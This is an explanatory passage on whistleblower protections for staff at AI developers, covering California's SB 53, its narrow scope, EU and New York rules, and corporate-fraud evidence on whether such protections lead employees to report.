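Whistleblower laws make it safer for employees to take a dispute outside the company. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief directors on disclosures every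 quarter, unless a disclosure accuses a director of wrongdoing.

These protections are narrow. SB 53's list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, and researchers who make models more capable may not count as safety staff. California's general whistleblower law, however, covers every employee who reports a legal violation. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection.

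Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough to get employees to report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Most of the named whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed. SB 53 offers no reward, and an employee who thinks a release is too risky may have nothing illegal to report, because many dangerous decisions at an AI developer would break no law.
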